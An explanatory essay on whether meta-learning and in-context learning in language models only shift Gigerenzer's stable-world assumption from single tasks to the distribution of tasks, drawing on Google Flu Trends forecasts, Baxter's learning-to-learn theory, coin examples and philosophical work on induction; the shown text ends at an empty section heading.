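# Does meta-learning only move the stable-world assumption to the distribution of tasks?

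## Learners trained on many tasks, and the claim that complex models need a stable world

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a machine-learning system on many separate problems so that it can learn a new one from a few observations. The best-known systems with this ability are large language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots. Given two or three examples of an unfamiliar pattern, these models often continue it correctly without being retrained.

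Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, holds that complex models predict well in stable situations, where tomorrow is likely to be the same as today, and that simple rules of thumb do at least as well in unstable ones. A system that learns new problems as they turn up looks like a counterexample to this stable-world principle.

### The stable-world principle

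Gigerenzer's standard examples of stability are chess and Go. Their rules are complete and never change, so a program can practice on millions of games of the same kind as the next one it will play. In an interview, Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, he contrasted these games with the coronavirus, the flu, and forecasts of whether a defendant will commit another crime. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, states the general principle that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with a lot of data, and that forecasters should simplify under uncertainty. The excerpt extends this principle to "all algorithms that use the past to predict an indeterminable future", which makes no exception for larger or newer models. According to the show notes of El Podcast's *Why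 AI Still Loses to Humans*, he also applies it to language models.

The principle rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. *Heuristics* (Neth and Gigerenzer, 2015) defines risk as a situation where a person knows all the options and consequences and can reliably estimate their probabilities, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, some of these are unknowable, as in planning a war. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) places ambiguity between the two, where all the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, as with a slot machine whose bias the owner keeps secret. Under uncertainty, the list of outcomes is itself incomplete, and in Gigerenzer's view no probability distribution over it is meaningful, not even a subjective one. He quotes Milton Friedman as an opponent, who thought we may treat people as if they assigned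 a probability to every conceivable event.

"Well-defined" and "stable" are separate conditions. A roulette wheel that the casino secretly re-weights every night is well-defined, because its possible outcomes can all be listed, but it is not stable. Gigerenzer's examples tend to satisfy both conditions (chess) or neither (epidemics), so it is hard to tell from them which condition a complex model needs.

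### Google Flu Trends against a single figure

The test Gigerenzer cites most concerns Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu in the United States from Google searches. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them linearly to predict the share of doctor visits that were due to flu. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes that share every week, with a delay. Google trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007, and its predictions for the following year had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. The model had learned that flu is high in winter and low in summer, and it missed the swine flu outbreak in the spring of 2009. Google then enlarged it to about 160 variables. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version predicted too many visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Google updated the service twice more before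 closing it in 2015.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, 2022) compared this record with the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal the latest official figure, which is last week's. The rule has no parameters to estimate. The comparison covered every week with a Google prediction, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. Google's mean absolute error (the average size of the miss) was 0.38 percentage points, and the rule's was 0.20. A forecast of zero flu every week would have missed by about 1.8 points. In the period after Google's first update, the errors were 0.38 and 0.19, so the swine flu does not explain the gap.

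The CDC revises its figures after first publishing them, and a forecaster working at the time would have had only the first version. On the first version, the rule's error rises to 0.27 and Google's to 0.42, so the rule still beats Google. But a two-parameter linear regression, refitted every week, did better than the rule, with an error of 0.24. On the final figures, the rule and the regression were practically indistinguishable. Both used only last week's official count, whereas Google used searches. The rule's advantage over Google therefore seems to come at least as much from using a recent, relevant observation as from being simple.

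Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, explains why the last figure is so useful. Suppose the average share of flu visits jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there. A model fitted to the earlier period keeps predicting about 2%, and misses by about three points every week until someone refits it. The last-value rule misses by three points once and then starts from the new level. It is less accurate in calm periods, because it copies last week's random noise into this week's forecast and so doubles the variance of the error. It also lags behind an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If the world is *stationary*, meaning that the probabilities governing it do not change over time, the best-fitting model gives the best forecasts and the last-value rule has no advantage.

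Castle concludes that the flu result shows the value of adaptability, and that Gigerenzer's group has confused this with simplicity. A complex model could be adaptable too. Katsikopoulos and colleagues offer a second explanation. A model with many parameters must estimate them from a limited sample, so its forecasts vary with the data that happen to be in that sample. A rule without parameters has no such variance, which can make up for its less detailed description of the world. They could not say how much of the result each explanation accounts for, because Google kept its algorithm secret.

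In another reply, which bears more directly on meta-learning, *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor point out that the flu test covers a single time series, and that forecasters increasingly train one "global" model on many series at once. Such a model can be more complex with less danger of overfitting (mistaking accidents in the data for regularities). Top entries in the M4 competition, a contest over 100,000 time series, worked this way. For epidemics, Ben Taieb and Taylor suggest training on many regions, where a disease spreads at different speeds but in similar patterns. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agreed that somebody should test global models in unstable settings. A global model becomes a meta-learner once it can work out how to forecast a series it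 wasn't trained on from that series' recent history.

### Training in two loops

A *task* is one learning problem, such as one region's flu series, one unknown function or one game. The *task distribution* Q gives the probability of each task. Meta-learning has two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop the learner faces a single task. Observations z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on arrive one at a time, and before each one the learner makes a forecast from those it has already seen. In the outer loop a training algorithm draws task after task from Q, runs the inner loop on each, and adds up the losses, which are penalties for bad forecasts. It then adjusts the learner's parameters θ to bring the average down:

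minimise over θ: E_{τ∼Q} [ Σₜ ℓ( A_θ(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), zₜ ) ]

Here τ is a task drawn from Q, the observations z come from that task, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over tasks and over the observations within them. A_θ is the learner with its parameters set to θ. Once the outer loop has finished, A_θ is a fixed procedure for turning observations into forecasts, and this procedure is the *adapter*. In use, θ stays as it is and only the inner loop runs, on a task that the adapter has not met before. (In some methods the inner loop also changes the parameters, by a few steps of ordinary training from a starting point that the outer loop has found. The division of labour is the same.)

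The transformer, the type of neural network in most large language models, fits this scheme fairly well. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve its average performance, over an enormous number of texts, at predicting the next word from the words before it. Texts differ in subject, author and format, so a network predicts the rest of a text better if it uses the opening to identify what kind of text it is. Training therefore favours weights that let the network learn from the earlier part of the input. This training is the outer loop, although nobody has divided the texts into tasks or written down Q. The inner loop runs whenever a user gives the trained model a new input. For example, given a few made-up words, each followed by its spelling backwards, and then one more made-up word, the model can spell the last one backwards too. The examples change the intermediate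 results that the network computes on the way to its answer, but not its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. For experiments, researchers often train small transformers on artificial sequences, each listing inputs and outputs of a newly drawn function, so that the tasks are explicit and the researchers know Q exactly.

This seems to answer Gigerenzer's objection to complex models where it is strongest. Google Flu Trends combined its search terms by a fixed formula, which engineers revised three times in eight years. An adapter revises its forecasts with every observation, without retraining, even if it has billions of parameters. It can also contain the recency heuristic as a special case. If the training tasks were all random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus fresh noise, the forecast with the smallest squared error would be the last value, and a successful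 outer loop would arrive at Gigerenzer's rule. On this view, nobody has to choose between a simple rule and a complex model in advance, because training on enough tasks can settle the choice.

### A new coin in every task

The remaining terms are easiest to define with a toy example. Suppose a mint makes coins with different biases. In each task, the learner gets a new coin with unknown bias p (the probability of heads), sees several tosses, and must give a probability that the next toss is heads. The task distribution Q describes how often the mint produces each bias. In this example, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

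Suppose the first three tosses are heads. Out of a million training tasks, about 250,000 will begin this way, and in about 200,000 of those the fourth toss will also be heads. The learner receives the same input in all 250,000 tasks, so it has to give the same forecast in each. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best forecast on average is the actual proportion, 200,000 out of 250,000, or 0.80. The same reasoning for k heads in n tosses gives (k + 1)/(n + 2). A well-trained learner will come close to this formula without being programmed with it.

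A second mint makes coins that are mostly close to fair, with biases that follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 10. The best forecast is now (k + 10)/(n + 20), which after three heads in a row is only 13/23, or about 0.57. The forecast differs for the same tosses because the learner has a different *prior*, the weight it in effect gives to each possible task before it sees any data from the new one. The outer loop learned that prior from the training coins. The *support* of Q is the set of tasks to which it gives more than zero probability (or, if biases form a continuous range, the biases for which every small surrounding interval has positive probability). Both mints have the whole range from 0 to 1 as their support. A third mint that made only coins with p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 would have a support of two tasks, and a coin with p = 0.9 would lie outside it.

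Change can now mean two different things. The first is change within a task, as when somebody swaps the coin after the fiftieth toss without telling the learner. The source of the tosses is then no longer stationary. Castle's example involves this kind of change, and an adapter can learn to handle it if its training included sources that switch. The second is change in the distribution of tasks, as when the first mint closes and the second takes over its customers. Each coin's bias is still fixed, so every task is as stationary as before, but the tasks now come from a new distribution, Q′. An adapter trained on coins from the first mint will still output 0.80 after three heads, although the right answer is now 0.57.

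Katsikopoulos and colleagues make a similar distinction for ordinary forecasting. In out-of-sample tests, the test data come from the same population as the training data, while in out-of-population tests they come from a different one. For an adapter, a new coin from the old mint is an out-of-sample test, and a coin from a new mint is an out-of-population test. Outside toy cases, the distinction depends on what counts as one task. If a task is a country's whole flu record, the 2009 swine flu was a change within a task. If each flu season is a task, it was an unusual draw from Q or the first draw from a Q′.

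Under Gigerenzer's definitions, the coins are a case of ambiguity, because their bias is hidden but heads and tails are the only possible outcomes. He accepts that methods that put probabilities on probabilities can handle ambiguity. But he thinks Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, needs a stable world so that the past can supply reliable priors. An adapter's prior comes from past tasks. Does training on many tasks free a complex model from its need for a stable world, or does that need now apply to the distribution of tasks?

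## The argument that the stability assumption only moves up a level

A sceptic can reply that the need for stability has only moved from the individual task to the distribution of tasks. An adapter can handle a change in bias from one coin to the next, but it still needs the coins to come from the same mint. This *relocation argument* has the following steps.

1. Meta-training picks the adapter with the lowest average loss over tasks drawn from Q.
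2. The result supports an expectation of low loss only for new tasks drawn from Q.
3. Training data cannot show that later tasks will come from Q.
4. So anyone who relies on the adapter assumes that Q persists.

The numbered form is a reconstruction. In *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020), Jonathan Baxter raises a closely related worry about his own theory and then answers it. Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about learning from experience in general.

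The conclusion in step 4 is that the assumption has moved from the single task to Q. Saying that it has "only moved" is a stronger claim, because it implies that meta-learning gains nothing, so the stable-world principle applies to adapters just as it did to Google Flu Trends. To support this claim, the sceptic needs a fifth premise, that assuming a stable Q is no safer than assuming a stable task.

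This fifth premise is true in some of the coin cases and false in others. If a clerk has always swapped the coin at random moments in every task, single tasks are unstable, but Q is stable because it includes the swapping. When a new mint takes over, Q changes even though each task is stable. The sceptic therefore has to argue for the premise case by case.

### An environment of tasks

Steps 1 and 2 rest on a theory that Baxter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, developed in the 1990s. It starts from the fact that a learner can generalise only if it is biased, meaning that it favours some answers over others before the data show which is right. Usually an expert supplies this bias by hand, for instance by choosing which features of an image a program should use. Baxter asked how a learner could acquire its bias from experience with many tasks.

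He represents a bias as a *hypothesis space* H, the set of functions from which the learner may choose its answer. A task is a probability distribution P over pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as photographs and the label "Mary" or "not Mary". An *environment* is the set of all possible tasks together with the distribution Q, which controls the tasks that the learner is likely to meet. The learner starts with a whole family of hypothesis spaces and looks for the one with the lowest value of

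er_Q(H) = ∫ inf_{h∈H} er_P(h) dQ(P)

er_P(h) is the average loss of the function h on the task P. The infimum (inf) gives the loss of the best function in H for that task, and the integral averages this loss over all tasks, weighted by Q. A hypothesis space does well on this measure if, for most of the tasks that Q is likely to produce, it contains a good solution.

The learner doesn't know Q, so it cannot calculate er_Q(H). What it can do is draw n tasks from Q, draw m examples from each, and calculate the average loss of the best-fitting functions on those examples. Baxter's main theorem gives the number of tasks that makes this measured loss a safe guide:

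n ≥ (288/ε²) ln(8C/δ)

The number of examples per task has to pass a similar threshold. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average er_Q(H) exceeds the measured loss by no more than ε for every space in the family. The family's capacity, C, is roughly the number of spaces in it, counting spaces with nearly the same losses as one, and a family with a larger C needs more tasks.

Baxter also gives a standard theorem about learning a single task. A learner that has seen enough examples drawn from P can expect its chosen function to do about as well on new examples from P as on those it has seen. In the theorem about environments, tasks take the place of examples and Q takes the place of P, which is exactly how the assumption moves up a level. This theorem holds for any Q, provided that the new tasks come from the same Q as the training tasks.

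Even then, the guarantee is about an average. If the measured loss plus the margin ε is 0.02, at most a tenth of the tasks that Q produces can have a best available loss of 0.2 or more. Baxter points out that performance on some tasks may be really bad. All the tasks from a new distribution Q′ could come from that bad tenth without contradicting the theorem.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) describes an experiment that fits the theorem's conditions. Baxter and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of the distance between images on examples of 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 new ones. Each new character was a new task, but all belonged to the same script. The theorem would not cover a switch to Arabic handwriting, although the measure might still be somewhat useful there.

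The relocation argument differs from this model in two ways. Baxter's learner picks a hypothesis space, and er_Q scores that space by its best function, even if nobody could find that function from a few examples. Step 1 is about adapters, which are judged by the forecasts they actually make. Baxter also assumes that the examples within each task are drawn independently from one fixed P, so his model assumes stability within each task as well as stability of Q. The assumption fully moves to Q only if a task may itself be a changing sequence, as with the clerk who swaps coins.

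### Hyper-bias

The theorem ensures that the measured loss is close to the true average loss, but both may be high. If the family contains no good hypothesis space for the environment, no amount of training will find one. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's *hyper-bias*, and he writes that the theory may seem to have replaced the problem of choosing the right bias with the equally difficult problem of choosing the right hyper-bias.

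He grants that some guesswork remains, because a learner that looks for a small set of useful features will do badly where no such set exists. But he thinks the hyper-bias can be "much weaker than the bias". In face recognition, the right bias would have to specify the features that distinguish one face from another, which is extremely hard for someone who knows little about faces. The right hyper-bias may be only that some small set of features works for all faces. The learner can then find those features itself.

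Baxter quantifies the gain for neural networks. If a network uses W adjustable weights to compute k features, and each task needs only a simple combination of those features, then each task requires on the order of k + W/n examples, where n is the number of tasks. With k = 10 and W = 1,000,000, and ignoring the constants and the terms for accuracy, a learner with a single task needs about a million examples. A learner with a million tasks needs about 11 examples of each, and once it has the features it can learn a new task from about 10. These figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning a single task takes a million examples. However, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* includes a lower bound of the same form for networks with yes-or-no features.

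This is a good reason to reject the claim that meta-learning gains nothing. Assuming that shared features exist is weaker than assuming what they are, and it greatly reduces the data needed. But Baxter's answer is about the choice of family, while step 4 is about whether Q persists. His theorem requires the same Q in training and in use, however weak the hyper-bias is. A weaker hyper-bias also means a larger family, which needs more training tasks. If tasks arrive at a steady rate, collecting them takes longer, so Q must stay the same for longer.

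A second model of Baxter's, based on Bayes' rule, is easier to apply to the coins. The learner starts with a set of possible priors and a *hyper-prior*, which weights each prior by its initial plausibility. It revises these weights as it sees more tasks. Suppose the learner knows only that a mint's biases follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to some number a. At the first mint a is 1, and at the second it is 10. After enough coins the learner will know a fairly exactly, and it will forecast nearly as well as if it had known a from the start. The assumption that there is some such number is much weaker than the assumption that it is 10. But the learner also assumes that all its coins come from one mint, and it needs that assumption just as much.

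### What it means to assume that Q persists

"Assumes" in step 4 can mean that a theorem needs Q to persist, because the proof fails without that premise. It can mean that success needs it, because the adapter will in fact forecast badly if Q changes. Or it can mean that the user needs a reason to believe it before relying on the forecasts. The relocation argument comes out differently in each sense. (Baxter does not draw these distinctions. The last of them comes from the theory of knowledge.)

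As claims about the theorem, the steps hold with one small correction. Training minimises the loss on the sampled tasks, and the theorem is needed to extend that result to an average over Q, so step 1 already uses a result that it appears only to describe. Step 2 is right that the guarantee covers only tasks from Q. Step 3 is also right, because the proof assumes that Q persists and so cannot establish it. Step 4 then follows. However, the adapter may still succeed on tasks that the theorem doesn't cover.

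Success is a separate matter, and we can calculate it exactly for the coins. We will call the mint where every bias is equally likely the mixed mint, and the one whose coins are mostly close to fair the near-fair mint. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in estimating a coin's bias after three tosses, k of which were heads.

| Forecaster | Coins from the mixed mint | Coins from the near-fair mint |
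|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained at the mixed mint: (k + 1)/5 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Adapter trained at the near-fair mint: (k + 10)/23 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Share of heads so far: k/3 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When the adapter trained on the mixed mint is tested on coins from the near-fair mint, Q has changed completely, yet the adapter's error falls slightly. It does worse than an adapter trained on near-fair coins, but much better than the plain share of heads. When the adapter trained on the near-fair mint is tested on coins from the mixed mint, its error rises from 0.10 to 0.25, which is worse than the share of heads. So steps 2 and 4 are false in general as claims about success. If training went well, the persistence of Q is enough for good average performance, but it isn't always necessary.

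The damage also shrinks as tosses accumulate. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two adapters forecast 0.600 and 0.598. *Grades of Inductive Skepticism* (Skyrms, 2014) gives the general result, extending one Laplace proved in 1774. With enough tosses, any prior that gives some probability to every interval of biases leads to forecasts close to the observed frequency. This doesn't establish how much of Q has to persist when there are few observations, and Q can be stable in weaker ways than staying unchanged.

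Step 3 has no bearing on success, because the adapter's loss tomorrow depends on tomorrow's tasks, not on what anyone could have shown about them today.

Step 3 does matter to what the user has reason to believe, but whether it is true depends on what "show" means. If it means "prove", the step is true, because no contradiction follows from supposing that the source of tasks changes tomorrow. If it means "give any evidence", the step is much more doubtful. When the training tasks are dated, a developer can train an adapter on the tasks up to 2020 and test it on those of 2021, then train on the tasks up to 2021 and test it on those of 2022, and so on. If the losses stay low every time, either Q has not changed or its changes have been harmless. Anyone who denies that this is evidence about next year must also deny that past regularities are ever evidence about the future, and that general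 scepticism counts as much against the recency heuristic as against an adapter.

Some philosophers would deny that the user needs evidence of this kind. Henderson's encyclopedia entry, *The Problem of Induction*, describes externalism, the view that a person can form justified beliefs by following a rule that is in fact reliable, without having any reason to believe that it is. In *Tracking Track Records*, Lipton similarly treats human ways of inferring as instruments whose central virtue is reliability. For an externalist, step 4 fails in the justification sense, because a user whose adapter is in fact reliable may rely on it without having shown that Q will persist. This is little help to a health service that must decide in September whether to use an adapter for the winter's flu, before it can know whether the adapter will still be reliable.

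The health service's assumption is more usefully stated in terms of exchangeability. Observations are *exchangeable* for a person if their order makes no difference to the probabilities that the person gives them. Henderson explains that this can be seen as a formal version of the idea that the future will resemble the past. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an infinite sequence this way acts as if the observations were independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution. Applied to tasks instead of observations (again a reconstruction), this means that users who think it makes no difference whether a task turned up before or after the end of training are already committed to a fixed Q. They need a reason, which may be good or bad, for treating next winter's tasks as interchangeable with those of past winters.

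Skyrms concludes from de Finetti's theorem that a person with exchangeable beliefs cannot consistently be an inductive sceptic, because they must expect the observed frequencies to settle down and must expect to learn them. But he also describes someone who is certain that a coin's bias toward heads is more than 1/2 when it is 1/4. This person is certain of learning the true value but never will. In the same way, a user's confidence that Q persists can be consistent and still be wrong.

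### Learning how Q changes

One response to step 4 is to train the learner for changes in Q. If mints have replaced one another many times, the learner can treat each mint as a draw from a distribution over mints, and learn how they differ and how long they tend to last. It could then recognise a change of mint from the first few dozen coins. It would no longer need Q to persist, but it would need mints to keep replacing one another in the same way. If that changes too, the learner could learn how it changes, and so on without end. This regress of task distributions is a reconstruction as well, but philosophers have long argued about other regresses with the same structure.

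The most famous version is David Hume's, from 1739. He argued that inferences from experience rest on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which philosophers now call the uniformity principle. No purely logical argument can establish it, since nature could change without contradiction. An argument from experience would be circular, because every such argument already relies on the principle. In the regress of task distributions, by contrast, each level has its own assumption. For example, the claim that the coins come from one mint is different from the claim that mints replace one another in a steady pattern.

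Henderson reports that Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha think Hume should have ended with a regress too. Even if every inference from experience presupposes something, there may be no single thing that they all presuppose. Sober thinks the regress still leads to scepticism, whereas Okasha suggests that infinite regresses may be less bad than vicious circles.

Hume also described something close to learning in levels. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, illustrates this with a forecaster who has often misjudged the chance of rain and can use that record to correct the next forecast. The correction is an inference about the forecaster's inferences rather than about the weather, so the process is hierarchical, not circular. But the forecaster may also misjudge the record. A forecast of exactly 2/3 may widen to a range from 1/2 to 3/4, and each further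 check adds new doubt.

Max Black used the levels to defend induction. In his proposal, as summarised in the University of Lisbon's *The Problem of Induction*, arguments at level k + 1 justify the rules at level k, and since there is no highest level, no argument has to justify itself. Brian Skyrms objected that any rule, however absurd, can gain support in this way. An example, which Henderson takes from Wesley Salmon, is a counterinductive rule that predicts that observed patterns will break. The rule has usually been wrong so far, so by its own reasoning it will be right from now on.

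Meta-training may seem safe from this objection, because a counterinductive adapter would have high losses and the outer loop would discard it. But the designers use low past loss as their test because they expect it to continue, so they are relying on ordinary induction when they reject the alternative. Moving up a level therefore adds no support of its own. Any support has to come from what people find there, such as a long record of mints that did replace one another in a regular way. (Gerhard Schurz offers a different way out, which Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, examines: to justify a method as the best one available instead of as reliable.)

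John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, rejects the picture of levels. In his view, facts about the subject justify an inference, and no universal rule does. *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* (Norton 2013) gives the example of bismuth. Chemists melt a few samples at 271 °C and conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature. They are justified because samples of one chemical element generally agree in such properties, which chemists know from research on atoms. Critics including Sober and Okasha reply that anyone who traces these facts back far enough must arrive at bare observations, which are too little to justify any inference.

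Norton answers by comparing mature science to an arch, whose stones hold one another up. He says the critics imagine knowledge as a tower, in which each stone rests only on those below it. When astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus, they rely on Newton's inverse-square law of gravity. But Newton had shown that the law follows from the planets' very nearly closed elliptical orbits. The law and the elliptical orbits therefore support each other, and neither belongs to a higher level.

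Norton does not discuss meta-learning, but if he is right, a reason to expect Q to persist needn't come from a distribution over Qs. For the coins, it could be an inspector's report that the mint still uses the same machines. For flu, it could be what doctors know about how the virus passes from person to person, which gives some reason to expect epidemics in a new region to resemble earlier ones. The regress is then no longer a problem in principle, and whether we can expect Q to persist depends on what we know about the source of the tasks. Norton makes his claim for mature sciences, where a great deal of such knowledge exists. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, whose next task is whatever a user types.

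A practical difficulty remains even if the regress is harmless in principle. Under Baxter's theorem, a learner needs many tasks before it can know much about Q, and by analogy it needs many task distributions before it can know much about how they change. It might see a million tosses but only ten thousand coins and four mints. There is less evidence at each higher level, so the top assumption has the least support. At the highest level, all of history is a single draw. Nobody then has to assume that one draw resembles another, but a single draw also gives no information about the next. Gigerenzer, who rejects probabilities over an incomplete list of outcomes, would presumably stop assigning them at a much lower level.

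### Turning the argument on simple rules

A defender of meta-learning can put "simple rule" in place of "adapter" and run the argument again. Anyone who uses the recency heuristic next winter because it beat Google Flu Trends assumes that next winter will be like the earlier ones in the respects that matter. Using it because flu levels usually change little from week to week takes for granted that they will go on doing so. If a disease had one case in odd weeks and five in even weeks, the rule would miss by four every time, while a constant forecast of three would miss by two. Gigerenzer himself judges a heuristic by how well it fits its environment, which he calls ecological rationality. The choice of a rule therefore depends on a lasting fit between the rule and its environment, just as the use of an adapter does. (Both this reply and the defence of simple rules that follows are reconstructions.)

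A defender of simple rules can answer that a rule with few or no fitted quantities has less in it that can go out of date. The coin example partly supports this. The share of heads contains nothing fitted to either mint, and its typical error stays between 0.24 and 0.28. The adapter from the near-fair mint has an error of 0.10 on coins from that mint and 0.25 on coins from the other. The share of heads is steadier, but on coins from the near-fair mint its error is nearly three times that of the right adapter and well above that of the adapter from the wrong mint.

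The number of fitted quantities is also a poor measure of the risk. A forecast of zero flu every week has none, yet it did far worse than Google Flu Trends. The two coin adapters each fit only one number, a, and forecast (k + a)/(n + 2a) after k heads in n tosses. A change of mint makes the forecasts much worse for the adapter with a = 10 but barely affects the one with a = 1, because the first relies more heavily on what it learned in training. Its training counts for as much as twenty imaginary tosses, ten of them heads, so three real tosses change its forecast little. With a = 1, the training counts for only two tosses.

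Baxter's theorem supports a better argument for simple rules. Someone who chooses among ten fixed rules is also learning from past tasks, but the family they choose from has a capacity of at most ten. The number of tasks that the theorem requires grows only with the logarithm of the capacity, whereas for a network that learns its own features it grows in proportion to the number of weights. A person with ten rules can therefore judge them on recent tasks alone, while a large network has to draw on much older tasks, from when Q may have been different. Baxter did not try to minimize the constants, and his bounds give the number of tasks that is enough, not the number that is necessary, so they indicate the direction of the advantage but not its size. If Q changes after the choice, the chosen rule may at first be as wrong as the network, but choosing again should take far fewer tasks from the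 new Q than retraining the network.

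## What has to stay the same from one task to the next

Step 4 of the relocation argument assumes that Q persists, and this assumption can be strong or weak. Baxter's theorem needs the strongest version, in which Q doesn't change at all. Other results need only a weaker version, but their guarantees are also weaker. The table lists four versions, from strong to weak. Q′ is again the distribution of tasks in use.

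| What stays the same | Coin example | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution: Q′ is Q | The same mint goes on making coins in the same way | The average loss in training is a reliable guide to the average loss in use |
| Roughly the distribution: Q′ is within a stated distance of Q | The mint's machines wear slightly | A guarantee that weakens, or costs more training, as the distance grows |
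| The range of tasks: Q covers every task in Q′ | A new mint makes the same kinds of coin in other proportions | A good adapter learns the new task eventually, but may start badly |
| The rule of change | Each coin's bias differs from the last one's by a random step of the same typical size | A good method for carrying information from one task to the next stays good |

If Q′ is the same as Q, the distance is zero and Q covers all the tasks in Q′. A small distance implies coverage under only some measures of distance. The rule of change doesn't fit neatly into this order. It holds if Q never changes, but it can fail when one mint replaces another, even if the old mint made every kind of coin the new one makes. It comes last because it alone allows every new task to lie outside the range of the old ones.

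Baxter's theorem also assumes that the tasks are independent. Pentina and Lampert (2015), in *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, proved a similar guarantee without that assumption, but it needs more tasks. Suppose a model trains on the flu records of 50 states over ten winters, which makes 500 tasks. If all the states in one winter depend on each other but different winters are independent, the 500 tasks narrow the uncertainty about Q only about as much as ten independent tasks would. So a global model's training data from many regions may contain much less evidence about Q than the number of series suggests.

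### Change as a hidden state

Suppose the clerk who secretly swaps coins has two of them and makes a swap with probability 0.01 before each toss. Each swap changes the probability of heads, but the probability of a swap and the biases of the two coins stay fixed. We can therefore describe this changing process with fixed probabilities if we include a hidden state (the coin now in play) as well as the visible output (heads or tails). Statisticians call this kind of description a hidden Markov model.

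We can repeat this move at every level of the regress. If the swap probability drifts, we add it to the hidden state, and so on until all of history is one draw from a fixed distribution over histories. Everything is therefore stationary at some level, but this is compatible with any sequence of events and gives no forecasts. The claim that the clerk swaps with probability 0.01 does give forecasts. It implies that the chance of one coin staying in play for 2,000 tosses is about two in a billion, and it determines how quickly a forecaster should discount old tosses.

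Every forecaster assumes stability at some level, so a sceptic doesn't make a case against meta-learning by saying that an adapter does too. A defender doesn't answer the sceptic just by pointing out that the world must be stable at some higher level. Both have to say what stays fixed and whether the learner has had enough chances to observe it.

Pentina and Lampert give an example where very little stays fixed. In each task, the learner must separate two classes of points in a plane with a straight line. The whole picture rotates by 30 degrees from one task to the next, so by the fourth task the correct line is at right angles to the first task's. The learner chooses from a family of transfer methods. Each method rotates the previous task's examples by some angle, adds them to the current examples, and fits a line to both sets. If the angle is 30 degrees, the old examples match the current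 task and the learner has twice as much data.

Pentina and Lampert prove that a learner can choose among such methods by their record on past tasks, and that its uncertainty about how the tasks change shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n − 1) after n tasks. Their key assumption is that each method's expected error doesn't depend on when in the sequence the learner applies it. They point out that without it, a method that worked on every past task might fail on the next one. That would happen here if the rotation changed from 30 degrees to 80. So the rule of change has to stay the same, as the sceptic predicted, but that rule is a single angle, and the tasks themselves never have to look alike.

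### Underestimating how often the source changes

The rule of change need not be exactly right either. Suppose a source emits 1 with probability 0.9 in its high state and 0.1 in its low state, and may swap states before each step. After a long run of 1s, it swaps to the low state and begins to emit 0s. How many 0s does it take for a Bayesian forecaster to assign about 90% probability to the swap?

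Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the exact updating rule for a source of this kind. If r is the current odds in favour of the high state and h is the swap probability that the forecaster assumes, the odds after the next observation are

[((1 − h)r + h) / (hr + 1 − h)] × 9 after a 1, or × 1/9 after a 0

The fraction in brackets allows for a possible swap since the last step. The factor of 9 is there because a 1 is nine times as likely in the high state as in the low one. The table gives the resulting probability that the source is now in the low state after an unbroken series of 0s.

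| Assumed swap probability | One 0 | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 90% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% | 98.5% |
| 0, after fifty 1s | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

With h = 0.01 the forecaster needs three 0s, and with h = 0.0001 it needs five or six. With h = 0, every 1 multiplies the odds by nine and every 0 divides them by nine. If the forecaster began with even odds and then saw fifty 1s, it needs fifty 0s to return to even odds, and a fifty-first makes it 90% sure. After a thousand 1s, it needs a thousand and one 0s to be that sure.

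The difference arises because a possible swap limits confidence. However long the run of 1s, the fraction in brackets can never exceed (1 − h)/h, which is 99 for h = 0.01 and 9,999 for h = 0.0001, while h = 0 sets no limit. A swap probability that is a hundred times too low therefore raises the limit about a hundredfold, and two more 0s nearly make up for this by dividing the odds by about 81.

Assuming too many swaps also makes forecasts worse. In the high state, the source still emits a stray 0 one time in ten. With h = 0.01, a stray 0 after a long run of 1s lowers the forecast for the next 1 from 0.89 to 0.82, although the true probability is still 0.9. With h = 0.0001, the forecast stays at about 0.90. In this example, an adapter needs only a rough estimate of how often the source changes, as long as it allows for some change.

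People can learn such a rate from experience. In one of Glaze and colleagues' experiments, 48 people saw a series of stars and judged which of two triangles each star came from. The source switched between the triangles at a rate that was constant within each block of trials but varied between blocks, from 0.05 to 0.95. Nobody told the participants the rates or when they would change. The rates that best explained people's choices correlated at 0.72 with the true rates.

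### Networks trained on sources that switch

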